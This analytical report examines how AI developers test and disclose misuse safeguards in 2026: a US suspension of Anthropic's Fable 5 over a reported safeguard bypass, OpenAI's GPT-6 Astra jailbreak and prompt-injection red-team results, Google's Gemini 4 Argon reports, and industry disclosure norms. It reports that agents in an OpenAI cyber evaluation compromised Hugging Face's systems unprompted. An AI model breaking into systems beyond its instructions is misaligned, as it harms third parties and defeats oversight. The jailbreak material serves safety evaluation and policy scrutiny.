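Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an export control directive at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12. The directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, whether inside or outside the United States.

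Anthropic disabled both models for all customers because it had no reliable way to check every user, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). Its other models stayed available. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known use of US export controls in this way.

Anthropic gave the fullest public account of the government's reasons, but that account was second-hand. It wrote that the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. According to Greenberg Traurig's summary of the company's statement, Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a possible way around the safeguards on certain cyber tasks, including finding software vulnerabilities. Anthropic called the issue narrow and complained that it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

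Government statements acknowledged the restrictions but did not describe a bypass. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had issued the order. Two weeks later, Fortune (2026) quoted a department spokesman, Benno Kass, who spoke of keeping America's lead in AI while protecting its security. Fortune itself attributed the order to fears that people could circumvent the models' guardrails.

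SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* adds that officials raised their concerns through back-channel talks, and that Commerce reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. SecureBio is not neutral, since it had advised Anthropic on its 2025 threat model and cites the episode in arguing for formal, independent testing. But its account fits Anthropic's description of a formal order that arrived without a written explanation.

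### Could the published evidence have settled the dispute?

Comparing what officials found with the June 9 card could have settled part of the disagreement. Anthropic had already disclosed in the card that the AI Security Institute had, within hours, obtained answers about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. If officials had found something similar, that kind of weakness was already public, and the disagreement was about whether it was acceptable. If they had found a universal jailbreak that worked through long attacks, they had evidence against the card's central claim.

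The public statements don't establish which it was. The mention of finding vulnerabilities suggests the lesser problem, but that description came from Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in calling the problem narrow. Settling the question would require knowing which tasks the bypass worked on, how reliably it worked, how much skill it required, and whether it gave more help than Opus 4.8 would have. Officials could have published these details without revealing the method.

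Even a complete answer about Fable 5 would not have explained why the order also restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic had already lifted Fable 5's cyber filters for Mythos 5's vetted users, so a way around those filters does not by itself justify restricting Mythos 5. The government may have worried about the model's underlying abilities, about foreign access to them, or about how well Anthropic vetted its partners. The statements from Kass and Anthropic do not show which of these concerns applied.

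### What restored access

On June 26 the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to redeploy Mythos 5, the less protected product, to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, Fortune reported. The department mentioned no change for Fable 5 in its letter. Allowing Mythos 5 to return first suggests that officials trusted a few approved users more than the filters on a public service.

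The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. Anthropic restored access through its own apps and API first. It promised to do the same on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms "as quickly as possible", according to The Free Press Journal.

Explanations for lifting the export controls differ. According to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*, the controls ended after Anthropic added more safeguards. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave a broader explanation, writing on X that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026), which could cover much more than resistance to jailbreaks.

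Anthropic also said that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, had tested both the new and the earlier safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". This is the closest thing to an official verdict on the dispute, but the public learned of it from Anthropic, the company under scrutiny. Readers also can't tell from the quoted phrase who attacked the safeguards, for how long or with what result.

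If the earlier safeguards were already extraordinarily strong, as the verdict suggests, it is unclear why Anthropic needed to add more before the department would lift the controls. The researchers may have reassured officials about the original filters, while the additions closed one specific gap. Lutnick's statement neither confirms this nor rules it out. Access returned after the changes, but that does not prove they were the reason.

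According to SecureBio, the Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the restrictions. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* quotes Anthropic's conclusion that the industry needs a consistent way to assess and fix problems. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

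## OpenAI's and Google's reports on their 2026 flagship models

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with different safeguards for different users, as Anthropic had done with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OpenAI published test results for only some of these configurations. Google's two documents on its flagship, Gemini 4 Argon, run to 231 pages, but a commentator who worked through them often could not tell what the scores meant.

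OpenAI described Astra's safeguards in three documents. *Path to Astra* (2026) came out two days before the model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and the *Safety overview* (2026), which largely repeats the card's opening summary, came out on launch day. Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out which protections a model needs. A model at that level can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

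### Whom OpenAI expects to attack

For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI describes two kinds of attacker. It designed its current safeguards for a novice who wants to use a known pathogen. It is also starting to prepare for an expert who wants to create a new one, in case a later model could help with that. OpenAI assumes that an attacker would probably need repeated, tailored help over many steps, so it worries less about a single leaked answer. Anthropic made much the same assumption in 2025.

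For cyberattacks, OpenAI considers well-resourced attackers and smaller operations. It gives three examples of catastrophe: an exploit that spreads by itself through widely used software, disruption of industrial controls or other critical infrastructure, and a break-in to international financial systems that costs billions of dollars. It expects attackers to keep trying, to split a harmful project across several accounts, and to take over the accounts of trusted users.

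OpenAI's description of attackers is more specific than the "bad actors" in Anthropic's 2026 cyber threat model, but it doesn't give their budget, time or number. So nobody could use it to recruit matching testers, as Anthropic did for its 2025 uplift trial in biology.

OpenAI adds the danger that Astra might break into a system without anyone asking it to. According to OpenAI, this had already happened with another model, when agents running one of the company's cyber evaluations compromised the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Filters that look for malicious requests may not help in such cases, so OpenAI also monitors Astra's reasoning and actions for signs that it is exceeding its instructions.

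### Ordinary accounts and Daybreak accounts

Astra's safeguards vary by user. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, while OpenAI relaxes some safeguards for members of Daybreak, its programme for vetted security professionals. Accounts that OpenAI considers higher-risk get a version of the model that refuses more requests. Approved life-science organisations can apply to a separate programme for biology.

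| Configuration | What OpenAI reports |
|---|---|
| Model alone, without filters | Refused 91.5% of cyber jailbreak prompts |
| Ordinary access | Completed 2.4% of requests for proof-of-concept exploits |
| Daybreak Blue | Completed 92% of the same requests |
| Stricter setting for higher-risk accounts | Scored 0.977 out of 1 on a biology safety test |
| Trusted Access for Biology Research | A description of the vetting, with no separate test result |

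A proof-of-concept exploit is working code that shows an attacker could use a flaw, and defenders write such code to decide what to fix first. Only the rows for ordinary access and Daybreak Blue use the same test, and the jump from 2.4% to 92% comes from changing the user's permissions. A report that gave either number without naming the kind of account would mislead readers.

In a separate OpenAI test of more advanced cyber requests, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of them, even with Daybreak Blue. OpenAI has loosened its safeguards much further for an earlier model. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026) reports that a specially trained model in the higher tier, Daybreak Red, completed 95% of the advanced requests, compared with 1.5% for the standard GPT-5.6.

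OpenAI presents the Daybreak Blue figures as evidence that its safeguards let defenders work. The figures also show what a thief could get from a stolen Daybreak account without a jailbreak. OpenAI requires individual members to turn on Advanced Account Security and continues to monitor their use, so it might catch the thief. But it does not estimate how often accounts are stolen or how quickly it would notice a theft. The safeguards section also contains no separate jailbreak result for Daybreak Blue.

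Capability scores can confuse readers in the same way. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that the public version blocked exploit creation and that Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench. Both statements can be true because the results in *Path to Astra* reflect Daybreak Blue access, not the default product, as a note there explains. Someone who missed the note might conclude that the public version's safeguards had failed completely.

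The UK AI Security Institute has also published a result for Astra that it obtained with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. Such a result shows what the model might do if the filters failed or someone got around them, but not how often the public product would do the same or whether the filters would have stopped it.

### Differences between ChatGPT and the APIs

OpenAI is unusually clear about where it can monitor Astra for unauthorised actions. It monitors the model in ChatGPT, the coding product Codex and the Responses API, an interface for software developers. It does not monitor Astra in the Chat Completions API, where the model cannot reason and use tools at the same time. Even in the Responses API, OpenAI cannot link some requests into a full session or pause them automatically.

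OpenAI's report is less clear about safeguards against malicious users. OpenAI says that its thresholds for acting against accounts vary by product and will change, but it does not list them or break down its jailbreak results by product. A business choosing between Codex and the API can therefore learn where the monitor for unauthorised actions works, but not whether a jailbreak is more likely to succeed in one than in the other.

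### What the 91.5% measures

OpenAI's most prominent safeguard result is that Astra refused 91.5% of cyber jailbreak prompts, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. *Path to Astra* gives both percentages without mentioning that OpenAI had switched off its filters for the test. The system card discloses this and adds that the production filters make jailbreaks much more difficult, so the product may block more than 91.5% of these prompts.

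The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol favours Astra, though. OpenAI created the prompts with automated attackers instructed to defeat earlier GPT models, so those models were bound to score badly, as OpenAI acknowledges. The gap is even larger in biology, where Astra refused 97.3% of high-risk jailbreak prompts and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8%. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training, so Astra had not just learned to recognise them all. But an attacker who adapted to Astra might succeed more often than one whose prompts were written for older models.

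OpenAI's second test was closer to real misuse. Automated attackers conversed with the model and changed their approach based on its replies. For a budget of n attempts, the model passed only if all n attacks failed. This is the right way to count if one success is enough to cause harm, as in the invented example of the service without an effective ban. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than earlier models, but it ran this test, too, without the production filters.

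A percentage means little without a description of the test behind it. If Astra refused 91.5% of the cyber prompts, then 8.5% of those attacks succeeded, each a single prompt from a malicious user. The card also gives an attack success rate of 8.5% for an unrelated test by Gray Swan, a company that attacks AI systems to find weaknesses. Gray Swan tried prompt injection, in which the user is the innocent target, on a version with safeguards and counted an attack as successful if at least one of 15 attempts worked.

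Attackers can also choose another model from the same family. OpenAI added two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, to the card on September 22. Without filters, Luna refused 73.0% of the most severe biology prompts, compared with 98.2% for Astra. OpenAI treats Luna as highly capable in biology, so an attacker who failed to jailbreak Astra might try Luna next.

### What outside testers found

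Four private organisations tried to jailbreak Astra, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. They used a special testing API that showed which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attack, which an ordinary attacker would not learn. Their failure is therefore better evidence for the safeguards than a failure on the public product would have been.

How much better the result is depends on what counted as a jailbreak. A jailbreak had to unlock prohibited behaviour without making the model much worse at the task. This is sensible for cyberattacks, since an exploit that doesn't work is of little use. But OpenAI does not state how much prohibited help a jailbreak had to unlock or how much loss of ability disqualified it, so the result could leave out a weaker jailbreak that produced a few useful answers. OpenAI also does not name the testers or report how many hours they spent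 or how many attempts they made.

OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits. The company says it put mitigations in place and is still testing them, but it does not say how many jailbreaks it found. Its red team could read the model's reasoning and the safeguards' internal policies, so outsiders might have needed much longer to find the same weaknesses. One part of this work used about 200,000 GPU-hours, which is hard to translate into the effort of a human attacker.

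SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that had advised Anthropic, tested Astra's biological safeguards. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%.

SecureBio's 82.9% is lower than OpenAI's own result of 0.998 out of 1 for safety on severe biology requests, even though SecureBio tested a version with safeguards and OpenAI tested the model alone. The results probably differ because the two organisations used different requests and drew the line between safe and unsafe in different places. In an earlier assessment, SecureBio noted that the answers a model gives instead of refusing vary in how dangerous they are. OpenAI also writes that SecureBio had two safeguarded configurations of Astra, but it gives only one set of refusal figures and doesn't say which configuration they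 describe.

In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four research organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would independently evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The arrangement includes rules on publication, so the assessors may be able to supply some of the information missing from the Astra card.

### What OpenAI withholds

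The card's safeguards section summarizes an internal Safeguards Report, which OpenAI keeps private because parts of it could help attackers. OpenAI also withholds its three detailed biological scenarios, each with a different pathogen and threat actor, because it considers them information hazards, though it showed them to selected outsiders for feedback. It doesn't name the software in which Astra found previously unknown flaws, because the makers may not have fixed them yet.

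These are good reasons for withholding details of pathogens and unpatched flaws. They don't obviously apply to the number of hours the four organisations spent, or to whether a result came from an ordinary or a Daybreak account, since an attacker wouldn't learn from either how to get past the safeguards.

### How OpenAI decides that the safeguards are enough

The 2025 edition of the Preparedness Framework groups the evidence on misuse under three claims. The first, robustness, is that malicious users cannot get dangerous help because the model refuses and resists jailbreaks. OpenAI could support this claim with red-teaming, the frequency of jailbreaks in earlier releases, and results from bug bounties and benchmarks. The second claim is that monitoring would stop malicious users before they did too much harm. The third is that people given special access can be trusted not to cause severe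 harm. The Astra card follows the same outline, with sections on refusals, monitoring, account enforcement and trusted access.

The framework lists these forms of evidence as examples, without requiring OpenAI to produce all of them or setting a minimum result for any. For Astra, an internal Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation based on the private report, and OpenAI's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient. The objection is that an outsider cannot point to any result that would have stopped the launch. If Astra had refused 80% of the cyber prompts instead of 91.5%, a reader could not tell from the framework whether OpenAI had to delay the launch.

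Samadi's *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, which examines eight releases by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, makes a related criticism. It argues that such documents make a company publicly answerable for a model even when the evidence that mattered most to the decision to release it stays inside the company.

Leaving room for judgement is defensible, because a fixed pass mark can go out of date as attackers improve, and a company could meet it by choosing easier prompts. Anthropic set no numerical target in 2025 either. OpenAI has also acted on its judgement by delaying parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened protections. But it did so after finding that Astra might be dangerously capable and after the Hugging Face incident, so the delays do not show what OpenAI would do if a safeguard test went badly.

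A middle course would be to keep the final judgement but publish, before testing, the results that would trigger a delay. OpenAI could do this as part of rewriting the framework, which was under way in August according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

### Google's documents for Gemini 4 Argon

Google introduced Argon around the start of October. It published a 14-page model card and a 217-page safety and security report. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reviewed both at length in *Gemini 4 Argon*. He welcomed the amount of material but found the longer report frustrating because it often focused on the wrong details and gave scores he had no way to interpret.

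Google organises its assessment around what a model can do. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, published for an earlier model in November 2025, defines a critical capability level as the point at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Google sets each level by analysing the main foreseeable ways a model could cause such harm. Readers need that analysis as well as the level to know whether Google had a lone novice or a well-funded group in mind. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* applies misuse levels to three areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

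According to Mowshowitz's summary of the model card, Google could not rule out that Argon had reached some of Google's thresholds. Google's case for safety therefore depends on the safeguards. But the passage he quotes on red-teaming states only that the results "satisfied required launch thresholds". It doesn't give those thresholds or the success rate, so a reader has to look for them in the longer report.

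Mowshowitz also accuses Google of comparing Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash on some measures and with Gemini 3.1 Pro on others, so that Argon always comes out ahead. OpenAI compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on prompts built to defeat older models, so Astra's lead also depends partly on how the company set up the comparison.

The card lists the places where people can use Argon: the Gemini app, the API, AI Studio, the coding platform Antigravity, AI Mode and Gemini for business. The list doesn't show which of these products the testers attacked.

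Google also treats vetted access differently from public access. Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026) reported in July that the company was expanding access for trusted researchers, governments and biosecurity partners. Under Google's framework, these count as "low-risk" restricted releases, not public deployments. Vetting reduces the number of people who might misuse a model, but the label describes the expected users. A restricted release would still need its own safeguard results, including results for misuse through a stolen account.

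In November, Google replaced Argon with Gemini 4 Neon, which ranks below another new model, Gemini 4 Carbon, so Argon's documents no longer describe Google's strongest model. Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* reported that a cyber version of Neon would go to trusted defenders through a programme called Fairwind. This gives Google a cyber programme similar to OpenAI's Daybreak, and Google likewise needs to report results separately.

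According to Newsbricks' *Google Debuts Gemini 4 Neon*, Neon had an attack success rate of zero on Gray Swan's prompt injection evaluation. The article does not give the number of attempts allowed or say whether Gray Swan used the same attacks as for Astra, so this result does not establish that Neon is safer than Astra, whose 8.5% rate allows 15 attempts.

The table compares what the two companies' documents offer on each part of the threat model.

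| | OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra | Google: Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Novices using known pathogens; well-resourced and smaller cyber operations | Considered through capability levels based on paths to harm |
| Access routes | Monitoring described by product; jailbreak results not split by product | Six channels listed in the model card |
| What counts as failure | For cyber jailbreaks, prohibited help without much loss of ability | For red-teaming, missing a launch threshold |
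| Main result | Refused 91.5% of cyber jailbreak prompts, without filters | Red-team results "satisfied required launch thresholds" |
| Testers | OpenAI, SecureBio, Gray Swan and four unnamed organisations | Human and automated red teams |
| Missing from the main result | Effect of the production filters | Threshold and success rate |
| Vetted access | Daybreak and a biology programme; some results for Daybreak Blue | Trusted partners, treated as "low-risk" restricted releases |

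## The industry case for keeping full threat models private

The large AI companies share a rationale for withholding parts of their threat models. Their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, advises them to show "fully specified" threat models for biological weapons only to trusted contacts. OpenAI treated its biological scenarios for GPT-6 Astra similarly. The Forum's reasons are strong for withholding details such as the steps towards a weapon, but much weaker for details such as how many attempts the testers made.

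The advice appears in the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025), a brief that reflects preliminary thinking across the Forum's member companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

### Three tiers of disclosure

The Forum sorts the contents of a biological safety evaluation into tiers by who should see them. An asterisk marks items that may move to another tier depending on the results.

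| Tier | Who sees it | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | Research question; scientific field; high-level methods; participants' expertise; models tested\*; example tasks\*; method of analysis\*; main findings\*; methods and results for public benchmarks; limitations |
| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, trusted researchers and other developers | Fully specified threat models\*; in-depth methods; detailed interpretation of results\*; techniques for enhancing the model's abilities\* |
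| 3 | People responsible for guarding against the risk, such as the developer and sometimes a government agency | Specific weaknesses in a model\*; training data; private datasets |

Suppose a company runs a trial in which people without laboratory training plan an experiment with a model's help. It could tell the public what it wanted to find out, who took part, which model they used, how they did overall and how small the sample was. It would show the detailed method only to trusted contacts, if to anyone. If a participant found a reliable way to get hazardous answers, the company would tell only those who needed to act on it, at least until it fixed the problem or a set period, such as 12 months, had passed.

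For the most serious threats, the Forum advises keeping "fully specified" threat models mostly private, even within trusted networks. But it doesn't define that term or explain how much of a threat model a company may publish. A company could therefore claim to follow the advice whether it withheld everything, even the attacker's assumed budget, or published everything except the attacker's route to a weapon.

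The Forum wrote these guidelines for tests of what a model knows and can do in biology. It says little about safeguards beyond suggesting that companies publish general risk levels before and after mitigation. A company that cites the tiers to justify withholding details of a safeguard test, or of a cyber threat model, is therefore applying them outside their intended scope.

### Information hazards, attention hazards and the cautious default

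The Frontier Model Forum accepts that openness makes results more credible and lets other researchers repeat and compare studies. It weighs these benefits against information hazards and attention hazards. An attention hazard arises when publicity alerts malicious people to a possibility they might have overlooked, even if every fact was already available.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) advises companies to map a cyberattack stage by stage, find the stages that hold attackers back most, and work out where a model's help would make the difference. A company that did this for a biological weapon would have a list of the points where most attackers fail and the kind of help that would get them through. A complete threat model can therefore be sensitive even if all of it comes from published research, because the company has done part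 of an attacker's planning.

The tiers are deliberately precautionary, so companies should share information more widely only when they are highly confident that doing so will not create either hazard. The best defence of this rule is that a company can publish information later but cannot take it back once it is published.

Under this rule, a company needs a strong case for publishing but almost none for withholding, although withholding can also make people less safe. If a company has planned for the wrong attacker, outsiders who never see the threat model cannot point out the mistake. The Forum recognises the value of outside review but does not explain how much of that value would justify a small hazard.

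In an earlier comment to the US standards agency NIST, the Frontier Model Forum (2024) objected to draft guidance that asked developers to document their evaluations in enough detail for others to reproduce. It warned that excessive transparency could help malicious actors "bypass protections", and that published test questions would end up in the training data of later models and make the tests less useful. As a compromise, it suggested publishing some prompts and hiding the rest. That is sensible for test questions but has little bearing on the rest of a threat model.

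### More openness when a model lacks the capability

The Forum notes that some experts want companies to disclose more when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability (an "inability safety claim"). If the claim is true, the tests should reveal little that is dangerous, and outsiders need the details to check it. But when a model has crossed a capability threshold, the Forum accepts that researchers may withhold most potentially harmful information and publish only high-level information, such as an overall risk level.

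This means outsiders could lose most of the detail about safety tests just as safeguards begin to matter. Suppose a company's current model cannot help with a weapon but its next one can. The public might see detailed tests of the current model. The next model's safety would depend on filters and account bans, yet the public might see only "high risk before safeguards, low risk after".

Some of that loss is justified, because publishing what a capable model can do is more dangerous than publishing what a weak model can't do. But publishing how many hours a red team spent attacking the filters doesn't become much more dangerous as the model improves.

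Companies have gone beyond this minimum. Anthropic described the biological attacker it assumed for Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI described the cyber attackers it assumed for GPT-6 Astra.

### Who is in the trusted network

Sharing a threat model with a trusted network improves it only if someone there is able and willing to criticise it. The Frontier Model Forum's own network is narrower than the one listed in its tiers. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) explains that its members signed a sharing agreement in March 2025 and have so far piloted it among the six companies.

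The agreement covers weaknesses in models, threats to them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Recipients may use what they learn for nine purposes, which include improving safeguards and designing evaluations but not publicly criticizing another member's threat model. The Forum reports that the first year led to concrete safety improvements but gives no example. It is working to bring in other developers and exploring ways to share information with governments.

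Companies also show material to outsiders in other ways, such as tests by government institutes, so the Forum's network isn't the only check. But readers of a system card often can't tell whether an independent critic has seen the full threat model. A company could tell them, without revealing anything about weapons, by naming the reviewers and reporting whether they objected.

### Other explanations for vagueness

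The risk of helping attackers cannot explain every vague threat model. Anthropic, for example, described the people who might misuse Claude Fable 5 for cyberattacks only as "bad actors", and a line about their skill or budget would hardly have helped any of them. Several other explanations are possible, with varying evidence for each.

#### Legal liability

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* suggests that companies say less about risks than about capabilities partly because reporting risks could invite lawsuits. This is conjecture, and the paper does not report any company saying so. The Frontier Model Forum warns that information sharing quickly loses its value if participants expect regulatory penalties, competitive disadvantage or legal liability. The Forum was writing about exchanges within trusted networks, but fear of these consequences would presumably be stronger for a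 public report.

A precise threat model could worry a company's lawyers. If the company writes that it designed its safeguards for a lone novice, it has admitted that it did not design them for a funded group, and a victim's lawyer could quote the sentence. But vagueness also carries legal risk, since a customer could take an unqualified "99% blocked" as a promise about every attacker. According to the index, terms of use can help a developer defend itself in court. A clear statement of what the safeguards do not cover might help similarly.

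#### Competition

The index's researchers also suggest competition as a motive for secrecy, but they are discussing computing power, which companies may see as an advantage over rivals. Applying this to threat models is a further conjecture. A rival might benefit from copying a filter's design, but would gain little from knowing that its makers built it to guard against misuse by an undergraduate.

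A company could still fear looking worse than a competitor that disclosed less. If one developer reports that skilled testers bypassed its filters in two days and another reports only that its model "met launch requirements", the first may lose customers for being honest. A common reporting format would reduce this risk, because the second company's omission would be obvious.

Competition can also encourage disclosure. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored higher in the index than those that serve both businesses and consumers or only consumers. The researchers suggest that business customers ask for more assurance because they take on some of the model's risks. There were only four such companies, so this is weak evidence. The five Forum members in the index all ranked in the middle. The researchers guess that large companies want to avoid a poor ranking but have little to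 gain from a very good one. They found no evidence that the Forum coordinates what its members disclose.

#### Attackers who avoid the tested route

The Forum's 2024 comment to NIST describes the worry that publishing the operational details of evaluations helps people get around protections. The same reasoning could apply to a threat model. If a company announces that it tested only written requests, someone might try images instead.

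The usual reply to the case for secrecy is Kerckhoffs's rule that a defence should not depend on hiding its design. Anyone with an account can upload an image and see how the system responds. The Frontier Model Forum doesn't treat general weaknesses as secret. Its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) publicly lists the known limitations of each kind of safeguard beside its description.

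Some safeguards depend on concealment. One experimental idea in the same brief is to slow down suspicious users or give them less useful answers without their noticing. If a company published exactly when it does this, the safeguard would stop working. This is a reason to hide how such a safeguard works, but not whom it is meant to stop.

Protections against the theft of model weights offer a useful comparison. The index argues that companies can describe these protections, at the level of detail it requires, with "minimal, if any, loss to security". This argument is not about safeguard tests, and the index asks for much less than a full security plan. Still, Anthropic and Google, which cite security as a reason for withholding other information, both disclosed enough to earn the index's point for this disclosure.

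#### Safeguards that change faster than documents

Safeguards change quickly. The Forum warns in its 2025 taxonomy that better techniques may replace those that now look promising, and in its 2026 cyber report it tells companies to keep updating their threat models as attackers try new methods. Companies may stay vague to avoid publishing something that will soon be wrong, but this is conjecture.

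A date and a version number would solve most of this problem. Anthropic revised its system card for Fable 5 two days after launch, so quick corrections are possible. The assumed attacker also changes more slowly than the filters do, since a company might retrain a filter every week and still be defending against the same novice with a few months to spare.

#### Uncertainty inside the company

A company may be vague because it has not decided which attackers it is defending against. No company has admitted this, but the Frontier Model Forum's 2026 cyber report describes many unresolved questions. Many companies' policies refer to "significant" help for attackers, and the Forum concedes that nobody has settled what "significant" means. The policies generally leave out highly skilled, well-funded groups, although these may be able to do the most harm. Companies also have not settled whether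 to worry more about one attacker who carries out a huge attack or many novices who together overwhelm defenders.

The policies vary in precision. Amazon's cyber threshold refers to a "moderately skilled actor", such as someone with an undergraduate-level understanding of offensive cyber work. Google DeepMind's threshold, as the Forum quotes it, is enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional harm on a severe scale, and it doesn't specify a kind of attacker.

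The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) describes developers adjusting their safeguards to their threat models. A developer that does this must have at least a rough idea of the attacker, so complete indecision is unlikely. Where it remains unsure, it can publish the uncertainty. Readers would learn far more from "We have not decided whether funded groups are in scope" than from "bad actors".

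#### Lack of time

Companies may also have more ordinary reasons for not publishing threat models. One company that declined to take part in the index told the researchers that its team was too busy to prepare a report, and another thought this sort of transparency did not suit a business that sells to enterprises. But these reasons concern a questionnaire with 100 indicators. Writing down the assumed attacker, the access route and the number of attempts should take much less work, because the testers needed to know most of this to run the test.

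### Which details would help an attacker

Only some kinds of information in a threat model are clearly dangerous to publish. The table lists what an attacker could learn from each detail and the Forum's advice on disclosing it.

| Detail | What an attacker could learn | The Forum's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Steps towards a weapon and where people get stuck | A plan, or the part of one worth working on | Trusted networks; mostly private for the gravest threats |
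| A weakness that still works | How to get past a particular model's safeguards | Private until fixed or for a set period |
| Assumed attacker's skill and budget | Very little, since attackers know their own | None given separately |
| Access route tested | Which routes the company may not have tested | None given separately |
| Number of attempts or hours | Roughly how hard the testers tried | None for attacks on safeguards |

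The Forum's exceptions support publishing more of the last three details. It would make the expertise of a study's participants public, and publishing the expertise of a hypothetical novice would tell an attacker no more than that. In a footnote, it suggests that companies could publish the number of hours they spent enhancing a model's abilities before testing it. Publishing the hours spent attacking a filter seems no more hazardous. Many experts wanted companies to disclose more about the enhancements, but the Forum did not find enough agreement to put this in the public tier.

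Publishing these details can sometimes help attackers. If a company knows that its safeguards are weaker on one cloud platform, naming the tested routes could point attackers to the untested one. The company should fix that weakness before publishing the full list of routes. The number of attempts or hours is also more sensitive when the attack succeeded, because reading that testers succeeded in three hours might encourage attackers, while reading that they failed in 500 might deter them.

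Details that are harmless on their own can also help an attacker when combined. Someone who knows the tested route, the number of attempts and the kind of request that got through may be able to guess where to start. This is a good reason for a security team to read the whole threat model before publication and remove whatever reveals too much, but it doesn't justify withholding every detail from the start.

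The Frontier Model Forum had not updated the tiers to make these distinctions as of September 2026, according to its *Publications* page. Its latest biology brief, *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), does publicly discuss attacks by non-experts, sophisticated state and non-state groups, and AI agents that carry out biological work with little human involvement. It also describes in general terms how agents could help people choose and operate specialised biological software. The Forum evidently considers this level of detail safe to publish, but its members still have no shared guidance on whether to publish an attacker's assumed budget, the route tested or the number of attempts.

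## The UK AI Security Institute's template and a worked safety case

In early 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading AI models, gave developers a template for evaluating their safeguards. No developer appears to have published a completed copy. Three months later, Institute staff and outside researchers published *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer et al.), which shows how a hypothetical developer could turn red-team results into an estimate of risk. The estimate depends heavily on how long malicious people would keep trying before they gave up, which red-teaming can't measure.

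### The five principles

The template is a list of questions based on five principles for evaluating safeguards. *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* calls it "lightweight". The AI Security Institute wants developers to use the template both internally and when they present results to outsiders, to make evaluations easier to compare.

A developer begins by stating what its safeguards must achieve, and can base these requirements on rules it already has. For example, if its usage policy forbids malicious cyberattacks, the requirement is that the safeguards prevent users from carrying them out with the model. A test can then show that the safeguards fail to meet this requirement. The Institute also considers it valuable to name the threat actors and any assumptions.

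The Institute also suggests deriving requirements from a company's safety framework, but many frameworks would give a developer little to work from. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded 12 of them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The criteria cover risk management in general, so a low score doesn't prove that a company was vague about attackers.

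Next, the developer lists the safeguards it plans to use. The list can expose gaps, such as when a company has refusal training and filters but no access controls to stop a banned user from opening another account. The AI Security Institute accepts that some details are commercially sensitive and that not every reader needs all of them. Its template doesn't cover protections against theft of the model, so a developer has to argue elsewhere that those are adequate.

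The developer then gathers evidence. It can have a red team attack the whole system or single components, run the safeguards on existing sets of harmful requests, or use AI tools to search for weaknesses. Existing requests take little effort to run but mainly test resistance to known attacks. The Institute also wants third parties to gather evidence or assess the developer's evidence. Gathering it is the stronger check, because an outsider who only reads the developer's results may not discover an attack that the developer missed.

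The fourth principle is to plan regular reassessments, since people may find new jailbreaks after launch. Finally, the developer decides whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim that the safeguards meet the requirement and will continue to. The developer still has to decide how much evidence is enough.

The table shows what a company might write under each principle. The company and all its numbers are invented.

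| Principle | Invented answer |
|---|---|
| State the requirement | Safeguards on our chat product must stop novices with less than $30,000 from getting substantial help with a biological attack. The model may add at most 0.1 expected successful attacks a year. |
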